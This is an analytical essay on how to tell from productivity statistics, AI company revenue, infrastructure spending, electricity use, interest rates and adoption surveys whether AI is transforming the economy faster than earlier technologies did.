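AI might enormously speed up work in some sectors and leave others unchanged. The faster sectors' output then gets cheaper, their share of spending can shrink, and the slower sectors come to dominate GDP. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose half of all workers do jobs in which AI raises productivity by 20% a year. The other half do jobs such as nursing, where productivity doesn't change, and people want the two kinds of output in fixed proportions. As the jobs using AI need fewer workers, people move from them into jobs such as nursing. Overall productivity grows 9.1% in the first year, 5.0% in the sixth and 2.4% in the eleventh, and it can never more than double. If people instead bought enough of the cheaper output to keep each kind's share of spending constant, growth would stay at about 9.5%.

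In the fixed-proportions case, the statistics are right because half of what people want has become no easier to produce. Slow sectors could prevent an economic transformation even if AI's abilities were growing very fast, but they don't hide one from the statistics.

### When productivity rises for other reasons

Analysts could also credit AI with a rise in productivity that has another cause, such as weak hiring. The US economy grew 2.2% in 2025 while employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

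*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the economist Philip Luck of the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and have since been running down the surplus. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output itself accelerated, to about 5% a year. Luck compared industries using six measures of exposure to AI, one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. None predicted where productivity had accelerated or where growth in hours had slowed most, but the number of surplus workers an industry had kept did predict the slowdown in hours. But Luck's industry productivity data end in 2024, so this test can't rule out an effect from the much more capable AI agents that followed.

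Firms can also get more out of the same people and machines by working them harder. The San Francisco Fed publishes a version of TFP that removes this effect. This adjusted TFP grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew about 2.5%.

The data center boom is a third possible cause. The investment manager GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) points out that AI construction and equipment add to output but need little labor, which makes productivity look stronger. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to 0.6%. Productivity is now nearly 5% higher than it would be at the previous business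 cycle's growth rate, so data centers can explain only a small part of the pickup.

### What economists make of the recent gains

Erik Brynjolfsson, co-author of the J-curve paper, thinks AI's effect has started to show and the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the curve (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). In February 2026, he estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the previous decade's average. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, he cited fourth-quarter GDP growth of 3.7%, before the official figure was out. Current estimates are 0.2% for GDP growth that quarter and 2.3% for productivity growth in 2025. His theory also implies that measured productivity growth overstates true growth during the harvest phase.

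Furman sees a smaller effect. In July he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). That would be roughly a tenth of the pickup. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that he sees no AI miracle and that TFP has recently been falling.

The San Francisco Fed's model also gives mixed results. At the end of 2025 it put the probability of a high-growth period at 57% based on labor productivity but only 21% based on TFP. Workers might have more equipment without the economy having become more efficient. Or the economy could still be in the early part of a J-curve, when unrecorded reorganization holds down measured TFP. In the later part, when that reorganization raises output, TFP should rise too. The San Francisco Fed found a similar gap in the mid-1990s, shortly before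 the boom became clear, but that is only one precedent.

### Do flat statistics prove nothing?

Messer (2026) argues in the Fortune commentary *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the AI boom won't appear in productivity data until companies stop cutting costs and start building. Without a time limit, this kind of argument can explain away any number of years in which the data show no change. How long a change could plausibly stay hidden depends on its size.

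| Change | How long official statistics could miss it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises by half a point | Decades | The hidden investment in computers may have been this large |
| A repeat of the 1990s boom | About two years with wage and consumption data, a decade or more without | Growth varies a lot from year to year |
| Growth rises above 10% across the economy | One to three years | Hiding it for longer would take a huge diversion of hours |

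A fast change could stay hidden longer if it began in a small part of the economy. Suppose a sector run by AI makes up 0.1% of GDP and doubles every year. It adds 0.1 percentage points to GDP growth in the first year, 0.8 in the fourth and 6.4 in the seventh. A discontinuous transition could therefore run for about five years before it clearly showed in GDP, though for most of that time its economic effects would be small.

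Flat statistics in late 2026 are thus strong evidence that AI isn't already causing explosive growth, but only weak evidence against a boom like that of the 1990s. They are almost no evidence about research inside AI companies. They are also weak evidence against *AI 2027*, which has the acceleration starting only in 2027, though flat statistics in 2032 would be strong evidence against it.

### Faster sources

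Payroll records can show changes in employment within weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates monthly US job figures from a survey of employers, then later corrects them using tax records. In February 2026 the correction cut estimated job growth for 2025 by 403,000 jobs. Faster access to complete records would reduce such revisions, but those records don't cover output.

Surveys of firms could test the J-curve directly by asking what share of hours staff spend reorganizing work around AI. Furman divides firms into three groups: some that have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI, a majority that haven't seriously adopted it, and perhaps 10% that have already made large gains. If a regular survey found the first group shrinking and the last growing, it could show the J-curve's productivity gains months before industry statistics did.

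Company accounts come out every quarter. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, even though the effect isn't clear in national data. Executives may have other reasons to mention it. Mihov recalls an executive who told him that his company had blamed AI for layoffs when it had actually hired too many people during the pandemic. Audited revenue and staff numbers are more reliable than executives' explanations, although a firm can also increase its revenue per employee by outsourcing work or raising prices.

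## What do AI revenue, infrastructure spending and interest rates show?

Three kinds of financial data help show the pace of AI, and they come out sooner than national statistics. Revenue measures what customers pay for AI now. Infrastructure spending reflects what companies and their investors expect to sell over the next several years. Interest rates reflect how much growth savers and borrowers across the economy expect. In late 2026, revenue and infrastructure spending are growing very fast, while interest rates are only somewhat high.

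### What the leading developers earn

AI companies often report a "run rate", which scales up revenue from a short period to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026. Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. If customers paid $5 billion for usage in 28 days and $1 billion a month for subscriptions, the run rate would be $5 billion × 13 + $1 billion × 12 = $77 billion. If usage were 10% higher in those 28 days, the run rate would be $6.5 billion higher, even if usage fell back afterward.

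Booked revenue follows accounting rules and is harder to inflate. Anthropic booked $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to the stock market filing examined in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is a twelvefold rise, and *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports another for 2025 as a whole. Quarterly growth slowed during 2026, from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow more than fourfold in a year, but Anthropic warns in the filing that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

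OpenAI's revenue run rate passed $40 billion in August 2026, about double its level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). It later reached $50 billion, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that at the end of November it was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected.

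| Business | Latest revenue, annualized | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion (run rate, October 31) | Twelvefold in the year to the third quarter |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion (run rate, end of November) | About 2.5-fold since the end of 2025, but flat since September |
| Amazon's cloud division, AWS | $184 billion (third quarter × 4) | 39% in a year |
| Google Cloud | | 103% in a year |

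The cloud figures include a lot of ordinary computing, so they are a poor measure of AI sales.

OpenAI's plateau is weak evidence that demand for AI has stopped growing. Anthropic's run rate rose by about $10 billion in October, which raised the two companies' combined total by about 8% in a month. Some customers may have switched away from OpenAI, since early testers disliked its latest model. Total revenue across as many developers as possible is therefore a better indicator of a slowdown.

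Leaked figures can also be badly wrong. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion, while earlier reports had put it at about $70 billion. The error was as large as OpenAI's entire run rate at the end of 2025.

According to Anthropic's filing, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, and customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. AI is therefore spreading to new firms and growing within the firms that already had it. A firm's spending can rise before the slow reorganization that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, if its programmers just use more AI to do the same jobs.

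### How far is AI revenue from 1% of the world economy?

World GDP is about $125 trillion a year, and workers receive a little over half of it, or about $65 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together have a run rate of about $131 billion. That equals 0.10% of world GDP and 0.20% of world labor income. The time needed to reach a larger share is:

years = ln(target revenue ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

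If revenue triples every year, it would reach 1% of world GDP in about 2.1 years (ln(1,250 ÷ 131) ÷ ln(3)). The table holds world GDP constant.

| Target | Revenue needed | Years if revenue triples annually | Years if it doubles | Years if it grows 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of labor income | $0.65 trillion | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 1% of GDP | $1.25 trillion | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| 10% of labor income | $6.5 trillion | 3.6 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
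| 10% of GDP | $12.5 trillion | 4.1 | 6.6 | 11.2 |

Anthropic's revenue grew much more than threefold over the past year, and OpenAI's grew slightly less than threefold. If their combined revenue tripled every year, it would pass 1% of world GDP around the end of 2028.

AI revenue of $1.25 trillion, or 1% of world GDP, would be an extraordinary business success, but it would fit both views. Gartner forecast that the world would spend about $6 trillion on information technology in 2026, and firms could pay for that much AI largely by shifting and enlarging those budgets, as they did for cloud computing. They could not do this if AI revenue reached 10% of GDP, about twice the total Gartner forecast. Most of that money would have to come from what employers now pay people, or from new output. Reaching 10% by the early 2030s would therefore be strong evidence of a break from normal technology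 dynamics.

### Why revenue can mislead in both directions

Revenue can understate AI's value because users keep much of the benefit. If a lawyer pays $200 a month for a tool that saves ten hours of work, the developer's revenue includes the $200 but not the value of the hours saved. Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators keep as profit only about 2% of the value their innovations create. Price cuts widen the gap. A developer that halves its prices and doubles the number of units it sells has the same revenue as before, while doing twice as much work for its customers.

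Adding up AI companies' revenue can also overstate how much AI people are buying, because the companies are one another's customers. Suppose a programmer pays $100 for a coding app. The app's maker pays $70 to an AI developer, the developer pays $50 to a cloud company, and the cloud company spends $30 on chips. The four companies report $250 in revenue from one $100 purchase. GDP avoids this double counting by including only the value each company adds, so the revenue shares in the table are larger than AI's contribution to GDP would be.

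Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest returns to them as cloud revenue. Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment. Amazon's second-quarter results also included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its stake in Anthropic. A rise in Anthropic's valuation can therefore increase Amazon's reported profit without any increase in AI sales.

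The best revenue measure for detecting a break would count only sales to customers outside the AI industry. No company publishes one.

### What investors are betting on

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of the growth is in data centers and the chips inside them.

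| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

The total was about $250 billion in 2024, so it has grown by roughly 70% a year. The plans imply little further growth in the last quarter of 2026, when the four companies have at most about $225 billion left to spend. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion but blamed late deliveries from suppliers rather than weak demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the year's total for five companies at up to $828 billion.

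If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return, each $730 billion of spending has to bring in about $193 billion a year for five years, after paying for electricity and staff. If the companies kept spending that much every year, they would eventually need about $960 billion a year from equipment bought over the previous five years. That is more than seven times the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, although the cloud companies also use their data centers for advertising, search and ordinary cloud customers. It is also less than 1% of world GDP, so the build-out could pay off for investors without explosive growth.

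The same goes for share prices. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026)). By December 4 the shares were trading 45% higher, which implies a valuation of about $2.2 trillion. If investors want a return of 10% a year for five years and expect the company then to be worth eight times its annual revenue, it would need revenue of about $440 billion in 2031, or 0.35% of today's world GDP. That would be a remarkable increase, to five times its current run rate, but investors would still be betting on a very large company in a recognizable economy.

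Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026)). That averages more than $100 billion a year, compared with current run-rate revenue of $81 billion. Contracts like these are better evidence of what a company believes than its executives' forecasts, because the company has to pay even if it is wrong, but they aren't evidence that the belief is correct.

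Current demand seems to exceed what Anthropic planned for. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. This spending was the main reason for its operating loss. OpenAI is in a weaker position. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year.

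### The Bank of England's warning

The big cloud companies used to pay for their data centers out of profits, but now they also borrow. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. In its November Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others.

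Circular investment affects how well these figures measure AI's growth, as well as financial stability. If a chip maker invests in an AI developer, which rents data centers from a cloud company, which buys the chip maker's chips, one investment raises spending and revenue at several companies. If investors lose confidence, all of those figures fall together. Growth at all three companies is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

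Shares in normal technologies have crashed too, such as British railway shares after 1845 and telecom shares in 2000. But a crash in AI shares wouldn't rule out a discontinuous transition, because AI capabilities could keep improving afterward, though more slowly if developers could no longer afford as many chips.

### Railways, power lines and fiber-optic cables

Comparing investment with GDP shows how unusual the build-out is. The historical figures below are rough because nobody compiled national accounts in the 1840s.

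| Build-out | Yearly investment at its peak, share of national GDP |
|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | About 7% |
| US railroads, late 19th century | About 5–6% |
| US electric utilities, 1920s | About 1% |
| US telecoms, 2000 | About 1% |
| Four cloud companies, 2026 | About 2.3% of US GDP |

As a share of GDP, spending on the AI build-out has passed that on telecoms and electrification but is well below that on the railways. The 2.3% figure is imprecise because it includes Amazon's warehouses and data centers outside the United States but leaves out many other companies that build data centers. AI chips also wear out or become obsolete within several years, while a railway embankment can last a century, so the same share of GDP buys a less durable asset.

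Investment in a single technology above 7% of GDP would have no clear peacetime precedent in a large economy. In the United States, 7% of GDP is about $2.2 trillion a year. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 70% a year, it would reach that level around the end of 2028.

Even then, the figure alone wouldn't show that AI had departed from normal technology dynamics. Britain reached 7% during a speculative mania, and the railways were still a normal technology. A stronger sign would be spending that stayed above 7% for several years and was funded by sales to customers outside the industry, since investors can fund a mania for a year or two but not indefinitely.

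### How much electricity the build-out needs

Electricity use is harder to inflate with circular deals because it measures the power that data centers actually draw. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). This is somewhat under 2% of the world's electricity. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency projected data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase.

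Doubling in five years means growth of about 15% a year, which is fast for electricity demand but far slower than AI revenue growth. For revenue to triple each year, developers would have to use a much larger share of data center power or earn far more from each kilowatt-hour.

The IEA expects supply to be the constraint. Projects are waiting for grid connections, and chip packaging, memory and power equipment are in short supply. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, and some will never be built. On the normal-technology view, physical obstacles like these should slow AI down. If electricity use rose much faster than projected, that would suggest the obstacles were weaker than expected. Growth in line with the projection would be less informative, because better algorithms could make AI far more capable without using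 more power.

### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Some economists think interest rates are a better indicator of whether people expect explosive growth than AI revenue or investment, because rates depend on the decisions of almost everyone who saves or borrows rather than on a few companies.

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save today. They would rather spend now, or borrow and repay the loan when money is plentiful. If many people think this way, lenders become scarce and borrowers have to offer higher rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish formalize this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2025). It starts from a standard equation in economics:

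real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth of consumption)

The real interest rate, which is the rate minus inflation, equals impatience plus expected consumption growth multiplied by aversion to uneven consumption. Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it next year, and aversion to uneven consumption is how strongly they dislike being poor in one period and rich in another. If impatience is 1% a year, aversion is 1 and people expect consumption to grow 1.5% a year, the real rate is 2.5%. Raising expected growth to 30% raises the real rate to 31%.

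Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that fear of human extinction would also raise real interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they don't expect to live to spend the money. Low long-term real rates would therefore be evidence that markets don't expect AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone soon. Using data across countries and over time, they find that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

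### What current rates rule out

The United States sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields directly measure real interest rates. Since 1997 the ten-year yield on these bonds has ranged from about −1% to a little over 4%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found it elevated in July 2026, but not decisively outside its historical distribution.

Suppose investors think there is some chance that 30% growth will begin in five years and continue for at least another five, and otherwise expect 1.5% growth throughout. If their impatience and aversion are the same as before, the price of a bond that pays out in ten years is an average over the two outcomes, and that price determines the yield.

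| Chance of explosive growth beginning in five years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 7.3% |
| 100% | 16.8% |

If bond investors thought explosive growth was more likely than not, rates would be far higher than at any time since these bonds were introduced. Even a 25% chance would push rates to a record. But a 10% chance would raise them by less than a percentage point, which ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy can also do. The effect is small because a 10% chance of a bond becoming worthless to its owner can cut its price by only about 10%, which adds about one point to the rate when spread over ten years. Current rates are therefore good evidence that bond investors as a group don't consider explosive growth in the next decade likely, but weak evidence that they consider it impossible.

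In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for a more direct signal by examining US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if each release had made investors expect much faster growth. In a simple version of the model above, this means investors lowered their growth expectations or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. However, there were only about 15 releases, and bond yields also react to other news.

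### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Bond investors may be wrong about AI. Professional forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, and bond traders have less reason than those forecasters to study AI. Investors who know better won't necessarily correct bond prices. They could borrow at today's low long-term rates or bet that bond prices will fall, but such a bet can lose money for years before it pays off, and few fund managers have clients that patient. A correct bet on human extinction would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to collect.

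A more fundamental problem is that the equation uses the growth of savers' own consumption, not of GDP. Suppose AI makes output grow by 30% a year, but most of the gains go to a few shareholders. Workers who expect to lose their jobs would save more. People might also save more if they thought owning capital would soon be the only way to earn an income. This extra saving would push rates down, so they could be low even if many people expected AI to transform the economy.

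High interest rates are ambiguous too. Companies that borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centers compete with other borrowers, so a large but normal investment boom would raise rates, as would growing government deficits. A modest rise in real rates is therefore weak evidence for either view, but a ten-year real rate above about 5% with no obvious fiscal or monetary cause would be hard to reconcile with normal technology.

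The ten-year rate also reflects only growth expected before late 2036. Investors who expected explosive growth in 2040 would have reason to demand a higher yield on a 30-year bond but not on a ten-year one. If AI changed their expectations for the more distant future, the gap between the two yields should widen first.

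## Is AI being adopted faster than earlier technologies?

Generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code) has gained users faster than personal computers or the internet did. Its lead is much less clear when measured by hours of use, and few firms have reorganized their work around it. Reports of record-breaking adoption are usually based on the number of users.

### The S-shaped curve

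New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining non-users become harder to win over. The standard model of this S-shaped curve is the logistic function:

share of people using it = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

Here the ceiling is the share who will eventually adopt, *t* is the year, *m* is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and *r* is the growth rate at the very start. Growth slows as the ceiling gets closer:

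growth rate = r × (1 − share ÷ ceiling)

When almost nobody has adopted the technology, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the growth rate is nearly constant and the curve looks exponential. Both curves in the table start at 1%, with an initial growth rate that doubles the share each year and a ceiling of 100%.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.9% |
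| 3 | 8% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 16% | 13.9% |
| 5 | 32% | 24.4% |
| 6 | 64% | 39.3% |
| 7 | 128% (impossible) | 56.4% |

Surveys are often off by a few percentage points, so an observer could not reliably tell the curves apart until adoption had reached about 15–25% of its ceiling. Nobody knows that ceiling in advance. If only 40% of people will ever want a product, an observer could tell the curves apart once about 6–10% of people had adopted it.

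Both views therefore predict a steep early rise in adoption, so observing one doesn't help decide between them. A later slowdown doesn't help either, because user numbers have to level off once most people have adopted AI, even if it is transforming the economy.

### Four measures of adoption

People often mix up four measures of adoption: how many people have tried AI, how many use it regularly, how many hours they use it, and how many firms have reorganized work around it.

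| Measure | Latest US or international figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tried it | 61.8% of US adults aged 18–64 say they use generative AI (second quarter of 2026) | 44.6% (third quarter of 2024) |
| Regular use | 39.2% of US workers used it for work in the past week (second quarter of 2026) | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) |
| Hours of use | 6.3% of US work hours involve it (second quarter of 2026) | 4.1% (late 2024) |
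| Reorganized firms | About a quarter of organizations using AI, in an international survey (mid-2026) | |

The first figure comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming. The three economists ask people whether they use generative AI, not how often, so someone who asks a chatbot one question a month can count as a user. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports the next two figures, which come from the same survey. The average over all workers, 6.3%, is about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week.

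Stricter definitions of adoption give much smaller numbers. In May 2026, 52% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 30% at least a few times a week, and 15% daily, according to Gallup surveys compiled by Worklytics. Daily use had grown fastest, from 4% three years earlier.

Surveys also give different results when they seem to measure the same thing. A Federal Reserve survey described by The Washington Times (2026) found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job in October 2025. Bick and colleagues put the figure for the same quarter at 40.7%. The gap equals about a year and a half of growth at the recent pace, so only changes within a single survey reliably show how fast adoption is growing.

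The figure for reorganized firms comes from *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026). McKinsey classed 6% of respondents as "high performers", meaning that they credited AI with at least 5% of their organization's operating profit and with significant value. Nearly three-quarters of this group said their organizations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, up from 55% a year earlier. One-quarter of the other respondents said the same. Respondents were describing their own employers, and they could interpret "fundamentally" in very different ways.

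### Is the number of users still accelerating?

OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two numbers can't be added, because many people use both apps and a monthly count includes people who open the app only once.

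ChatGPT's weekly users quadrupled in 14 months, from 200 million in August 2024 to 800 million in October 2025, according to *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026). The number then grew by only about half in the following year. If growth had followed a logistic curve toward the roughly 6 billion people who are online, it should have slowed much less. Competition partly explains the slowdown, since Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were also attracting users.

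The survey by Bick and colleagues covers all generative AI, so switching between products doesn't affect its results. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year. In the survey there were 0.81 users for every non-user in the third quarter of 2024, 1.20 a year later and 1.62 in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio grew about 49% a year in both periods, so adoption followed a logistic curve almost exactly. If this continued, 90% of working-age adults would use generative AI by late 2030.

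However, extending the same curve back to ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 implies that about 29% of adults were using generative AI then, which is far too high. Adoption must have been faster in the first two years than it has been since. This suggests a burst of curious early users followed by steady growth.

### How many firms use AI?

The best official source on firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Businesses report whether they used AI in any of their functions in the last two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% on November 1, 2026.

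Other sources give much higher figures, mostly because they cover different firms. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several of these sources. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

| Source | Share using AI | Who and what it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 25.0% | All US businesses with employees, most of them small; any use in the last two weeks |
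| Ramp, a company that handles business payments | 55.9% | Its own US customers; any payment for AI during September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | Firms run by the executives surveyed; active use |
| McKinsey | Nearly 90% | Respondents' organizations, 36% of which have revenue above $1 billion; regular use in at least one function |

AI adoption depends heavily on firm size. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI around the turn of the year, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Use was also narrow, with 57% of adopters applying AI in three or fewer business functions. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, but they report a response rate of only around 10%, so the results could be skewed if businesses interested in AI were more willing to reply.

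Changes in survey wording can look like changes in adoption. In September 2025, a chart of Census data showed AI use among large firms falling from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, and it showed 40.7% of large firms using AI. Much of that jump came from new wording. Until November 2025, the bureau had asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", which leaves out a marketing department's chatbot. In October 2026, an executive order made the bureau change the question again, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". In the first survey with that wording, the share of all firms reporting AI use dipped from 24.6% to 24.2%.

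Growth sped up between those two changes. The share, averaged over four surveys at a time to reduce noise, rose by 2.4 percentage points in the 20 weeks to late April and by 3.9 points in the next 20 weeks. That is slightly faster than exponential growth. Firms seem to have underestimated how much they would use AI. U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that in surveys from December to early May, 20–23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. By November, 25% were. Earlier forecasts had been closer. TechInformed reports that in late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to use AI six months later, and just over 21% did. One year of data can't establish a new trend, but this acceleration would matter if it continued.

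### Electricity, computers and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming compared the adoption of generative AI with that of the PC and the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. About 40% of US adults were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch. Personal computers had reached 20% three years after the IBM PC came out in 1981, and the internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995. But at work, generative AI spread about as fast as the PC had.

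Such comparisons depend heavily on the start date. If we count from 1975, when hobbyists could buy a personal computer, the PC took nine years to reach 20% adoption instead of three. If we count from 2020, when developers could use GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, generative AI's age in 2024 doubles. One way to avoid this problem is to measure how long a technology took to get from 10% to 50% adoption. The dates below are approximate, and the first three count households rather than people.

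| Technology in the United States | Reached 10% | Reached 50% | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in homes | 1908 | 1924 | 16 |
| Personal computers in homes | 1985 | 2000 | 15 |
| Internet in homes | 1995 | 2001 | 6 |
| Generative AI, adults aged 18–64 | Early 2023 | Early 2025 | 2 |

Generative AI is still being adopted much faster than earlier technologies. But technologies in general have been spreading faster over time, as Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* points out, so a new record partly continues that trend.

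AI also had a much easier start, because it runs on devices people already own. Electricity needed power lines and household wiring. The first IBM PC cost more than $5,000 in today's money, while anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free. Even comparisons between apps can mislead, because far more people are online now. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares ChatGPT with Facebook, which took eight and a half years to reach a billion users. But a billion was about 40% of everyone online when Facebook reached it in 2012, and about 17% when ChatGPT did.

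A fairer comparison would use hours or depth of use, but historical data are scarce. The share of factory machine power supplied by electric motors is partly comparable to the share of work hours involving AI. In the United States, the electric motor share rose from about 5% in 1899 to about 50% in 1919. Generative AI is now involved in 6.3% of work hours. If this share followed a logistic curve at its recent pace, it would reach 50% in about ten years, compared with about twenty for electric motors. This estimate is rough because it uses less than two years of data from the flattest part of the curve.

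### Quick access and deep adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people got access to AI unusually fast, but they argue that "deployment is not diffusion." Their AI as Normal Technology guide compares AI with dial-up internet. In the 1990s, people waited years for computers to get cheaper, and meanwhile learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house. A new AI ability reaches hundreds of millions of people at once, and each has to decide right away whether to use it. This makes adoption feel dramatically faster, but Narayanan and Kapoor think removing the wait has probably sped it up only slightly, because learning and reorganization still take time.

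They also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, far faster than Instagram or Netflix, because two months is too short for anyone to have reorganized their work. They added that growth then slowed, with ChatGPT taking another year to reach 200 million. Growth has since sped up again, which weakens that part of their argument. Their point about depth of use has held up better. Narayanan's World Bank slides compare the 40% of adults who use generative AI with the share of work hours that involve it, 0.5–3.5%. The latest figure for work hours is nearly double the top of that range but still small.

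Data on individual tasks support the same conclusion. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes AI adoption as "widespread but shallow." In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But of the roughly 2,000 work tasks in a government database, fewer than 3% are done with AI by most of the workers who perform them. People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, which suggests that learning to use it takes time even when access is free.

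People who expect a discontinuous transition reply that AI agents can do some of the work of adoption themselves, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them. An agent can write the software that connects it to a company's old database, move the records, draft the new procedures and train the staff. If a future agent could join a company as a remote employee does, with a login and instructions in plain English, the company might need to reorganize very little. Each better generation of AI would then shorten the delay before the next one was in use.

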